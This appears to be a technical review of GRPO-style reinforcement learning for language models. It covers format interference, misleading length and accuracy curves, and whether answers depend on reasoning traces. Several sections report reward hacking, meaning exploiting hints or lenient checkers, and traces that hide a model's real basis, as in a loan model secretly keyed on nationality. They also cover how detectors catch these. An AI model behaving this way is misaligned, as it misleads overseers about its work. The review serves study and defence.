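Chang and colleagues then tested whether learning one format makes a model worse at using another. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to box its answers and tested whether it would put them after hash signs when asked. Before training, it complied 95 per cent of the time. After training, compliance fell to between 21 and 60 per cent in four of five runs and rose to 98 per cent in the other. When the model failed to comply, it nearly always boxed its answer. Compliance also fell in the same four runs with two other wordings of the request.

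The model could still do the maths. When an extractor searched the whole response, the training format made almost no difference to GSM8K accuracy. The model had become worse at following the requested format, which would still matter to any program that expects it. This interference isn't inevitable, since there was almost none when OLMo-2 trained on two data formats that it already used more than 97 per cent of the time.

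A model can use the requested format and still put the wrong answer in it. In one test on MATH500, a model trained to put its answer after hash signs gave the correct value in a box but a wrong one after the hash signs in 67 of 500 responses. In one of these, it worked out −50 and then reported 50.

There is less evidence that format learning damages problem-solving on other tasks. Phan, Yang and colleagues found that training only on reasoning problems cut a segmentation score from 65.1 to 57.6, but this doesn't separate the effect of format from that of the narrow training data. Xin and colleagues, by contrast, found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths with a format-only reward raised its average score on four coding and science tests from 36.2 to 42.7 per cent, while training with a correctness reward raised it to 37.8 per cent.

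## Reading completion length and training accuracy together

During training, developers mostly watch average completion length and average training accuracy. A model that is learning to reason more efficiently can produce the same two curves as one that is learning a shortcut, so developers also need to measure accuracy on held-out questions repeatedly during the run.

### What the log contains

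Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a popular open-source implementation of GRPO, lists what the software records during a run. The most useful entries here are:

- the mean length of all completions, and of only those that ended on their own
- the truncated share, meaning the proportion of completions that ran into the length limit
- the average reward from each component, such as accuracy and format, and the total
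- the proportion of completions from groups in which every reward was the same, which therefore have no advantage
- the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model nearly always favours one next token
- the KL divergence from the reference model

Training accuracy is the average of the accuracy component of the reward. The total reward is a poor substitute because it can rise when only the format improves. The software records KL divergence only if the KL penalty is on. The penalty is off by default, so many logs don't include a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point.

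Mean length can fall without any change in how the model reasons. Suppose half of the completions finish at 1,000 tokens and the other half run until they hit the 3,000-token limit. The mean is 2,000. If training cuts the truncated share from 50% to 10%, the mean falls to 1,200, although the finished completions are as long as before.

*The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026) treats the spread of rewards within each group as the most important number. The guide equates this spread with the standard deviation in Hugging Face's log, but the current documentation describes that figure as covering the full batch. If a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, the standard deviation over the batch is 0.5, which looks healthy, but every advantage is zero. The proportion of groups with identical rewards reveals this problem.

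### Four patterns

Held-out accuracy narrows down the explanations for a change in length, but each pattern leaves something open.

| Length | Held-out accuracy | Likely explanation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The model repeats itself less, or finishes within the limit more often | Whether it solves problems better or only formats its answers better |
| Falls | Holds | It has dropped text it didn't need | Whether the test requires reasoning, or the same shortcut works there |
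| Falls | Drops | It has dropped reasoning it needed | Whether a shortcut, a length limit or a length penalty caused the change |
| Holds | Drops | It has fitted the training questions, or its written steps no longer support its answers | Whether it reasons worse or the extractor misses its answers |

The row a run falls in can depend on the choice of held-out test. In *Step-GRPO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on maths problems with plain GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Output shortened by a similar proportion in all three, but accuracy, shown here in per cent, changed differently.

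| Model | Change in length | Average of six benchmarks | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12% | 61.2 → 66.1 | 37.4 → 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13% | 79.3 → 79.3 | 55.1 → 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −10% | 79.9 → 80.9 | 62.1 → 54.6 |

The largest model's average score rose even though it lost 7.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, so four more correct answers on 60 AIME problems outweighed about 15 fewer on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions. The training limit of 16,384 tokens may also explain part of the shortening, since the starting models averaged between 15,000 and 19,000 tokens on AIME.

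In some kinds of training, unusually long output is the warning sign. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents that earned an extra reward for accurate predictions. Its rule gave a warning when entropy had declined, the prediction score had reached 0.95, and length had reached 95 per cent of its maximum. The rule flagged three collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. The researchers had set the thresholds on other runs, which makes the result more credible, but three collapses are a small sample.

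### A run that rewarded a bare answer

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the clearest case of completion length falling before accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single geometry problem, repeated to fill each batch, with eight completions per copy. The answer was 40, and a proper solution had to use two parallel lines, a labelled angle of 130 degrees and a right angle. But the model sometimes wrote only a boxed 40, which the checker accepted and GRPO reinforced.

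| Measure | Step 1 | Step 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 510.7 | 45.7 |
| Accuracy on AMC (competition maths) | 0.398 | 0.253 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 0.650 | 0.484 |
| Accuracy on OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 0.307 | 0.219 |

Completion length fell mostly in the first 20 steps, and accuracy declined afterward. By the end, the model solved 83 fewer of the 500 MATH problems. Accuracy stayed near zero on AIME 2024 and barely changed on Minerva Math, so the decline would not have been visible from those two tests alone.

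The order makes sense given how the training worked. The reward acted directly on the training problem, where a bare answer received the same reward as a full solution. The loss also divided by length, so each token in a correct 10-token answer had 50 times the weight of a token in a correct 500-token solution. The habit of giving short answers then had to spread to other problems before it could lower benchmark scores, and the model could still get some of those right with little working. Length is also the more sensitive measure, because it can change a little in every completion, while a benchmark score changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong.

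The study doesn't specify whether the lengths come from the training problem or the benchmarks. The training problem seems more likely, because a model averaging 46 tokens on MATH-500 would be unlikely to solve 48 per cent of it. If so, the model probably still wrote out some reasoning on the benchmarks, and the training log shows the shortcut at its most extreme.

Even within this study, short completions were not a reliable warning sign. Training on easy problems also tended to shorten completions, but all ten runs on a single easy problem ended with a higher MATH-500 score than the starting model. Training on hard problems often lengthened completions. Measurements of the model's internal activity linked the extra text more to connecting words such as "therefore" and "so" than to calculation. This means a stable or growing trace doesn't prove the reasoning is sound either.

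In a comparison of one easy, one medium and one hard problem, the model had to move much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, to reach a high reward on the hard one.

### A false alarm in robot training

In *VLA-Thinker*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control simulated robots. Before acting, the model writes out its reasoning and can call a tool that zooms in on part of the camera image. They first trained it to imitate reasoning examples from a larger model, then used GRPO. The model received a reward for completing the task and a small format reward for reasoning in the required tags.

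During GRPO, task success rose from about 0.82 to 0.96 while responses gradually got shorter. Von Csefalvay's guide treats a strong drift in mean length as almost always a sign of reward hacking, which would make this run suspicious. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the shorter responses to GRPO teaching the model to skip zoom calls it didn't need. The imitation stage had taught it to zoom in often, even in simple scenes.

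The held-out results support them. On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot manipulation tasks, success in unseen scenes rose from 95.0 per cent after the imitation stage to 97.5 per cent after GRPO, and success on the longest tasks rose from 94.0 to 96.9 per cent. The robot has to complete the task to earn the main reward, so a lucky guess helps much less than on a multiple-choice question.

However, the model it was built from acts without written reasoning and already succeeded 91.0 per cent of the time. A high success rate therefore shows that shortening the reasoning did little harm on these tasks, but it does not show that the model still relies on the remaining text.

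More detailed measurements could show whether the model dropped only redundant calls. If it did, zooming should become rare in clear scenes but stay common where the target is small or partly hidden, and the success rate in those difficult scenes should not fall. Forcing the model to make the calls it now skips should not raise its success rate either. Wang and colleagues' training curves combine all scenes, so they can't show whether this happened.

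### High training accuracy without transfer

Training accuracy measures how often the model answers the training questions correctly, regardless of how it reaches the answers. In the single-problem study, seven of the ten runs on hard problems ended with training accuracy between 98 and 100 per cent. Their MATH-500 scores ranged from 48.0 to 71.4 per cent, with four runs above the starting model's 64.0 per cent and three below it.

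How quickly training accuracy rises may reveal more than its final level. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, define the saturation step as the first step at which the average training reward, $\bar r_t$, reaches 99 per cent of its maximum for the run:

$$t_{\text{sat}}=\min\{t:\bar r_t\ge 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\}$$

Several models were trained on only eight maths problems. The table gives their gains in percentage points between the start of training and the saturation step.

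| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |

Llama's accuracy on the training problems rose fastest, but its accuracy on other problems improved least. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it had memorised answers. Llama's reasoning traces also supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did, according to a judge model.

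Their strongest evidence against relying on training reward comes from training on deliberately wrong labels. They replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer in a share of the 2,048 training problems. Llama's training reward on maths followed nearly the same curve with 90 per cent of the labels wrong as with none wrong, but its test scores worsened once at least half were wrong.

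The comparison between model families is harder to interpret because the Llama model was already instruction-tuned while the Qwen models were base models, so learning the answer format may account for some of Qwen's larger gains. Fast saturation also doesn't always coincide with poor transfer. On graph problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model saturated after 29 steps and gained 10.1 points on one held-out task, while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took 150 steps and gained 8.3. Developers can calculate the saturation step only after a run ends, because the definition uses the highest reward of the whole run.

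An experiment within the Llama family supports the idea better. Rahman and colleagues pretrained Llama-3.2-3B further on maths, then fine-tuned it on written reasoning. In later reinforcement learning on eight problems, its training reward saturated more slowly and its test scores improved substantially. Fine-tuning on the same questions with only the final solutions did not have this effect.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that a model can give up much of its training reward at little cost on the test. Every ten steps, they took the total change in each weight matrix since the start of training, $\Delta W$, and split it into components in order of size:

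$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Ye and colleagues kept only the first component of the change, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and continued training from there. On number puzzles, standard GRPO reached much higher training rewards than this restricted version, but test accuracy differed only slightly. They call this implicit reward overfitting because much of the extra reward apparently came from fitting the training set.

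Overfitting in this sense didn't make the test results worse, and the discarded components were useful. When Ye and colleagues kept only the first component of the finished update to a Qwen2.5-7B model, its instruction-following score fell from 78.2 to 74.6 per cent, and its score on a safety test fell from 77.4 to 73.2. They don't recommend the restriction as a way to improve training.

The ranking of two methods can even reverse between training and test. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, took 417 old AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 32 attempts. They compared GRPO with their own method, DAIL, which learns from expert solutions instead of a final-answer reward. The model first expands each expert solution into detailed steps. It then trains on those steps with the loss

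$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,M_{\text{full}})-\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,M_{\text{results}})$$

Here $M$ is the model in training, $M_{\text{full}}$ is a frozen copy that is given the whole expert solution, and $M_{\text{results}}$ is a frozen copy that is given only the solution's intermediate results. $M_{\text{results}}$ tends to jump from one result to the next without justification. Subtracting the second term, with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, discourages $M$ from doing the same.

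GRPO scored higher than DAIL on the training problems but lower on three sets of unseen maths problems. On those sets, it often scored below the untrained model when each model had many attempts per question. Ordinary imitation of the solutions gave the highest training scores but also transferred poorly to unseen problems.

Mendes and colleagues attribute GRPO's result to rare, lucky successes. This is plausible because the advantage formula gives the only correct completion in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65, regardless of how it reached the answer. Still, DAIL had expert solutions that GRPO lacked, and training only on problems that a model almost never solves is an extreme case. The comparison is good evidence that training accuracy is a bad way to choose between methods, but it doesn't measure how much shortcuts contributed to GRPO's result.

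Reward can also keep rising after a run has started to go wrong. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a search agent whose reward rose between about steps 60 and 120 while the probability the agent gave to correct responses slowly fell. That probability then dropped sharply, and the run collapsed. *What Broke & Why* mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For cases where reward rises and test scores fall, it recommends first checking each reward component and what the model is doing.

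### A minimum set of measurements

Five measurements would separate most gains in efficiency from shortcuts:

1. **Length and truncation.** Record the mean length of finished completions along with the truncated share, on both training and held-out questions.
2. **Accuracy reward.** Plot it separately from format and other rewards, with the proportion of groups in which all rewards are the same.
3. **Held-out accuracy over time.** Measure it before training and at regular intervals, on new questions of the same kind and on at least one other topic and answer format. Report each test separately, and use an extractor that accepts several formats.
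4. **Accuracy where reasoning is necessary.** Have the starting model answer held-out questions directly, then with a trace. Track the questions that it solves only with a trace.
5. **Support for correct answers.** Read a sample of correct completions from before and after the fall in length, and check whether the written steps lead to the answer.

The tests also need enough questions. If two checkpoints both score around $p$ on $n$ questions, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about

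$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints tested on separate sets of questions is 3.2 points with 500 questions per set and 12.9 points with 30. Using the same questions for both checkpoints usually reduces the error, but a 30-problem AIME set is still too small to detect a modest decline. *What Broke & Why* describes a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

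If completions shorten while accuracy holds on the questions that need a reasoning trace, and the remaining steps still lead to the answers, the model has probably become more efficient. If accuracy on those questions falls while training accuracy keeps rising, the model has more likely learned a shortcut, and the developer should go back to a checkpoint from before completions shortened.

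## Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning

To test whether an answer depends on the reasoning trace, researchers cut the trace off partway, make the model answer at once, and check whether the answer changes. The trace's length is not a reliable guide, because a short trace can contain everything the answer depends on, and even a long, sound trace can play no part in an answer that was determined before the first step.

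Suppose a model answers a four-option multiple-choice question and chooses B. The table shows how likely it would be to choose B if it had to answer after reading only part of its trace, with a second trace for comparison. The numbers are invented.

| Share of the trace kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early trace | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gradual trace | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

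After a fifth of the text, the model gives B a fairly high probability in the early trace but is still near chance in the gradual one, even though the two traces could be equally long and convincing.

If a model answers correctly when its reasoning trace is cut short, that is good evidence that it didn't need the rest of the trace. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it did need the rest, because models rarely have to answer from a partial trace in training and may handle the unfamiliar situation badly.

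### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, built two measures on this idea. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) compares the model's confidence in its answer at each cut with its confidence at the end. For a question $q$, a trace of $T$ tokens and the answer $y$ that the model gave, let $p_k$ be the probability of $y$ after the first $k$ tokens of the trace. Then

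$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T),\qquad \mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)=H\!\left(\frac{p_k+p_T}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p_k)+H(p_T)}{2}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Measured in bits, it reaches 1 when one probability is 0 and the other is 1.

At the five cuts in the early trace, the divergences are 0.039, 0.007, 0.007, 0 and 0, which gives a CIR of about 0.01. In the gradual trace they are 0.422, 0.371, 0.205, 0.039 and 0, and the CIR is 0.21.

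Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether another model could get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace, then ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the trace to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

The researchers describe SR as a lenient measure because a trace can pass with steps missing. It can also be too strict, since a sound sudoku trace that never copies out the grid might fail because nobody could follow it without the question.

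### Forty tasks under GRPO

Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can check. Each task had 20,000 training examples, and the models generated eight completions per question, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Eighteen tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. Training therefore didn't reliably increase the model's dependence on its reasoning. Tasks that started with low scores rarely recovered. In one extreme case, the Llama model's trace for a number puzzle ended up as the words "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in the prompt.

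The strongest evidence that low scores matter comes from a second set of models, which Yu and colleagues trained to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 points more accurate on average than reasoning first. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, reasoning first was 18 points more accurate.

CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. That threshold doesn't seem to be general, because both measures also rose when the researchers trained on the hardest level of MATH problems, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11 to 56 per cent. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, and the traces got longer and more detailed. This fits the earlier evidence that models keep reasoning on maths problems they can't solve directly.

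Trace length gave some indication of whether the answer depended on the reasoning. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation between trace length and CIR was 0.7. A trace of almost no words can hardly influence the answer, so very short traces are informative even though long ones may not be.

### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They first trained the model to imitate the reasoning, but not the final answers, in worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They then ran reinforcement learning as before. The table gives approximate results at the end of training.

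| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30 per cent without worked solutions and reached roughly 50 to 63 per cent with the larger sets of solutions. The solutions also taught the model how to do the tasks, so greater dependence on the trace may not have caused the higher accuracy.

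The other remedy, which needs no worked solutions, adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. To save computation, CIR is estimated from ten cuts. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same.

A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question. SR still rose. This check doesn't address a similar weakness in CIR, which a model could raise by delaying the decisive step until the end. The rise in SR under the CIR reward is some evidence against that, because just delaying the answer wouldn't make a trace easier to follow.

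### TRACE: how early the answer earns the reward

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used truncated reasoning traces to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training setup. Their method, TRACE, measures how early a trace can be cut off and still earn the reward. For maths problems, they sample five answers at each cut and record the share that the checker accepts. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of the trace kept.

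If only B earns a reward in the invented example, the expected reward at each cut is the probability in the table. Averaging the five values to estimate the area gives 0.90 for the early trace and 0.56 for the gradual one. A high TRACE score therefore indicates the same problem as a low CIR.

The two measures can disagree when a flawed checker accepts many answers. Suppose the checker accepts any negative number, and a model would answer −3 early in its reasoning but −48 at the end. The answer has changed, so CIR may be high, but the model would have earned the reward at either point.

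Wang, Joshi and colleagues deliberately created such flaws. In some maths runs, the prompt included the correct answer, labelled as the problem's ID number, and in others the checker accepted any negative number. In some coding runs, the prompt included the solution, and in others the checker accepted any program containing the keyword "else". They counted a response as a hack if it earned the reward with the flaw in place but failed without it, or failed when the hint was wrong.

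Most of the training used RLOO, which compares each completion's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. GRPO gave the same pattern. The researchers labelled a response as hacking if its TRACE score was above the model's average score before training.

An F1 score of 1 means that a detection method flags every hack and nothing else. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on prompts with hints, TRACE's F1 score came close to 1.0 in maths and stayed at 0.6 in code. Larger models that read the full traces levelled off near 0.7 in maths and stayed below 0.1 in code. Trace length and KL divergence changed in similar ways whether or not the model was hacking, so neither revealed the shortcut.

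The near-perfect maths score covers only the later part of training, because the evaluation began once the hacking model was earning more reward than a model trained without the flaw. By then, the hacking model had largely learned the shortcut.

TRACE also requires a reasoning trace that can be cut short. The researchers excluded one 1.5-billion-parameter model because it learned to write its code without any reasoning. A model that keeps writing after it has solved an easy problem can get a high score without using a shortcut. If the starting model already exploits hints, the threshold is higher and later hacking is harder to detect.

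Testing only the answers that earned a reward can distort the results in another way. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses a simple case in which a model is always right when it relies on its trace and otherwise right only when a shortcut is available. Suppose it relies on the trace for 30 per cent of questions and has a shortcut for 20 per cent of the rest. It then answers 44 per cent of questions correctly, and relies on the trace for 68 per cent of those. Testing only correct answers would therefore make the model's reliance on its trace look more than twice as high as it is.

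### ConfLens: when the model becomes confident

TRACE needs the checker and repeated sampling at every cut. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, avoid both with ConfLens, which measures only how confident the model is. After each reasoning step, they insert the tags that end the reasoning and open the answer, then look at the model's probabilities for the next token:

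$$C=\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token in the vocabulary. $C$ is the negative entropy, so it is zero when one token has all the probability and falls as the probability spreads out. The final score is the area under this confidence curve, and a high score suggests a shortcut.

If the three other options in the invented example share the remaining probability equally, the model's confidence during the early trace rises from −1.04 bits at the first cut to −0.37 bits at the last, and averages −0.61 bits. During the gradual trace, its confidence starts at −2 bits, meaning all four options are equally likely, and averages −1.44 bits.

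The formula doesn't record which answer the model is confident in. A model that was confident in C early on and equally confident in B at the end would appear committed throughout, even though its answer changed during the trace. CIR would detect the change. The formula also covers only the first token of the answer, so it is less informative for a long answer than for a single letter.

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of shortcut. The first, which required no training, was an explicit hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. For the other two, they trained the model using GRPO with five completions per question. One put the answer in the prompt without explaining it, and the other used a biased checker that accepted, for example, any maths answer divisible by 5. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the monitor that reads the trace.

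| Task and shortcut | ConfLens | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, explicit hint | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.641 |
| Maths, unexplained hint | 0.904 | 0.902 | 0.622 |
| Maths, biased checker | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.602 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.633 | 0.626 | 0.627 |
| Code, unexplained hint | 0.748 | 0.658 | 0.384 |
| Code, biased checker | 0.796 | 0.738 | 0.522 |

ConfLens and TRACE are about equally accurate on the maths shortcuts learned in training, and ConfLens is more accurate on the code ones. It is also faster, taking 0.35 seconds per maths question against 3.82 for TRACE. But the researchers chose the thresholds for both methods using labelled examples of the shortcut. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have such examples, and would probably get worse results.

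Both methods were less accurate at checkpoints where the model had begun to exploit the hint but did not yet fully rely on it. This is probably because such a model still solves part of the problem in its trace, so its confidence rises less abruptly. The methods are therefore least accurate when stopping a run would prevent the most damage.

### Early confidence without a shortcut

A model may also know the answer early because the question is easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They took the answers the models gave when forced to stop reasoning early, along with readings of the models' internal activity, and compared both with what a monitor could infer from the text so far.

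On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the models' answers were often fixed long before the text showed them. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, confidence grew more gradually, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose at almost the same rate as the evidence in the text. Stopping the models once their confidence was high cut token use by up to 80 per cent on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

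Early confidence therefore doesn't prove that training has taught a shortcut. Comparing checkpoints on the same questions helps, but a model that has really become better at a task may also need less of its trace. Researchers still need held-out accuracy to distinguish skill from shortcuts.

Traces can also become more informative without affecting the answer more. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace that an inserted hint had changed a model's answer. This often became easier during the first 300 steps of GRPO. They link the improvement mainly to more predictable outputs and more attention to the prompt, not to a stronger effect of the trace on the answer.

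### The theorem that GRPO favours correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect better results from final-answer rewards. It assumes that groups are large, that rewards vary somewhat within each group, and that correct traces lead to the right answer more often than faulty ones do, which the researchers call logical coherence.

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again the success rates of correct and faulty traces, and $p$ the share of correct ones, correct traces then have a positive average advantage. Faulty traces have a negative one,

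$$-\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training should therefore make correct traces more common.

Wen and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths. The share of its correct answers that also had correct reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses to them still contained flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar gap in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers, which scored much lower on AIME 2024 when its reasoning also had to be correct.

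The theorem's conclusion reverses when a shortcut succeeds more often than sound reasoning. Suppose every prompt contains the answer as a hint. Sound reasoning succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while traces that adjust their working to match the hint always succeed, so $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=1$. If the traces are split evenly between the two kinds, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Sound traces then get an average advantage of −0.5 and hint-matching ones get +0.5, so GRPO trains the model away from sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that logical coherence can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect traces.

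Guessing usually weakens the assumption without breaking it. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, split a model's success rate on a question into two parts:

$$p_q=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g$$

The model reasons its way to the answer with probability $p_r$. When it doesn't, it still gets the answer right with probability $p_g$, which is 0.25 for random guessing among four options. If $p_r$ is 0.2, the model is correct 40 per cent of the time. Reasoning still has the higher average advantage, but half of the correct completions that training reinforces are guesses with no useful reasoning.

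Wang, Basu and colleagues also found that 56 per cent of the MATH training problems have answers from a limited set, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. By their estimates of the chance of guessing each type of answer correctly, random guessing would solve only about 1.5 per cent of all the problems. A model that favours common answers might do better, but random guessing is a much smaller problem here than on multiple-choice questions.

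The theorem also concerns whether a trace is correct, not whether the model uses it. If a model is equally likely to reach the right answer whatever it writes in the trace, the reward no longer favours sound reasoning over filler.

### Reasoning text left over from training

The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that training can leave such filler in place. GRPO reinforces every token of a successful completion, including text that happened to accompany the right answer. Some of the reasoning may have helped early in training, but once the model can find the answer internally, completions with and without that reasoning earn the same reward. The text can therefore remain after it stops helping.

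The post's main evidence comes from an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, described in *Do models say what they learn?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to approve or reject loan applications under a hidden rule that approved every Canadian and rejected every American. Within about 150 steps the model had learned the rule, which it followed in 99.5 per cent of new cases. Yet nationality never appeared as a reason in its traces. They discussed income, age and employment, and described the same small budget deficit as minor for a Canadian and serious for an American.

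Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation without a trace. It still followed the rule in 73.6 per cent of cases, or 81.3 per cent when the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. Arditi concludes that the model mostly didn't need its trace, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But random guessing would follow the rule about 50 per cent of the time, so the model lost roughly a third to a half of its advantage over chance.

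Another test on the same model suggests that its recommendations did depend on the trace. The researchers kept the original trace, changed the nationality in the prompt and asked for a new recommendation. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following the trace when it had one. Nationality apparently determined which justification the model wrote, and the justification then determined the recommendation. The trace was therefore a misleading explanation, but "vestigial" is too strong a description.

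The two tests measure different things. Removing the trace shows whether the model can manage without it, and changing the prompt while keeping the trace shows whether the model follows it. A model can do both, so neither test is enough alone. (Gradient-based measures estimate the answer's dependence on the trace without removing anything.)

How long unused reasoning text lasts also depends on the training settings. The loan experiment included a small reward for using the reasoning tags, which encouraged the model to keep that section of its output. Standard GRPO divides by response length, which favours shorter correct answers and should gradually remove unused text even without an explicit length penalty. Dr. GRPO drops this division, so unused text may last longer, though none of these experiments compared the two.

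## Constraints that keep reasoning in place

A constraint can improve a model's results on new tasks without changing its training accuracy. Several solutions often fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new tasks. The constraint helps if it removes solutions that fail on those tasks and keeps one that works. Researchers call this a regularising effect.

### A puzzle with three points

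*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a family of puzzles. The smallest has three points, and the correct rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0, but the training data include only the first two moves.

A learner that can choose any function can fit this data perfectly and still map 2 to 0, 1 or 2. Only 0 is right, but all three choices give the same training accuracy.

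Now suppose the learner's function has to consist of some map $f$ applied four times. The learner can choose any $f$ it likes, but 2 can now go only to 0:

- Sending 2 to 0 is possible. Let $f$ be the correct rule itself. Three applications bring every point back to where it started, so four have the same effect as one.
- Sending 2 to 1 is impossible. Nothing would lead back to 0, so $f$ would have to either swap 1 and 2 or leave both in place. Four swaps cancel out, so 1 would end up at 1 instead of 2.
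- Sending 2 to itself is impossible. With only three points, repeating any $f$ leads into a loop within two steps, so four applications starting from 0 must end on a point that $f$ keeps returning to. They would have to end at 1, but 1 goes to 2 and never comes back.

Five applications are not enough. The learner can still use the correct rule, because five steps backwards around the loop are the same as one step forwards. But it can also use the map that sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, because swapping 1 and 2 five times is the same as swapping them once. Starting from 0, that map visits 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, which fits the training data.

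| Number of applications | Where 2 can go if the training data fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 or 1 |
| 6 | No function fits the data |

More repetition is therefore not better in itself, and three applications even force the wrong answer. The constraint works only if the correct rule satisfies it and the wrong rules don't.

Xue and colleagues show that, for $n$ points and at least $n-1$ applications, only the correct rule remains when the number of applications shares no factor with $n$ but shares one with $n-1$. This condition holds for one number in three when there are three points, and for about 79 per cent of the numbers from 2,310 upwards when there are 2,311 points.

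Another of their examples is closer to a neural network. A simplified transformer estimates the coefficients of a linear equation from examples, improving its estimate over $k$ steps. The inputs have one of two variances in training and a different variance, $\gamma$, in the test. For any even $k$, the best solution has no training error, and its average squared error per coefficient in the test is

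$$\left(\frac{(a-\gamma)^k-b^k}{a^k-b^k}\right)^2$$

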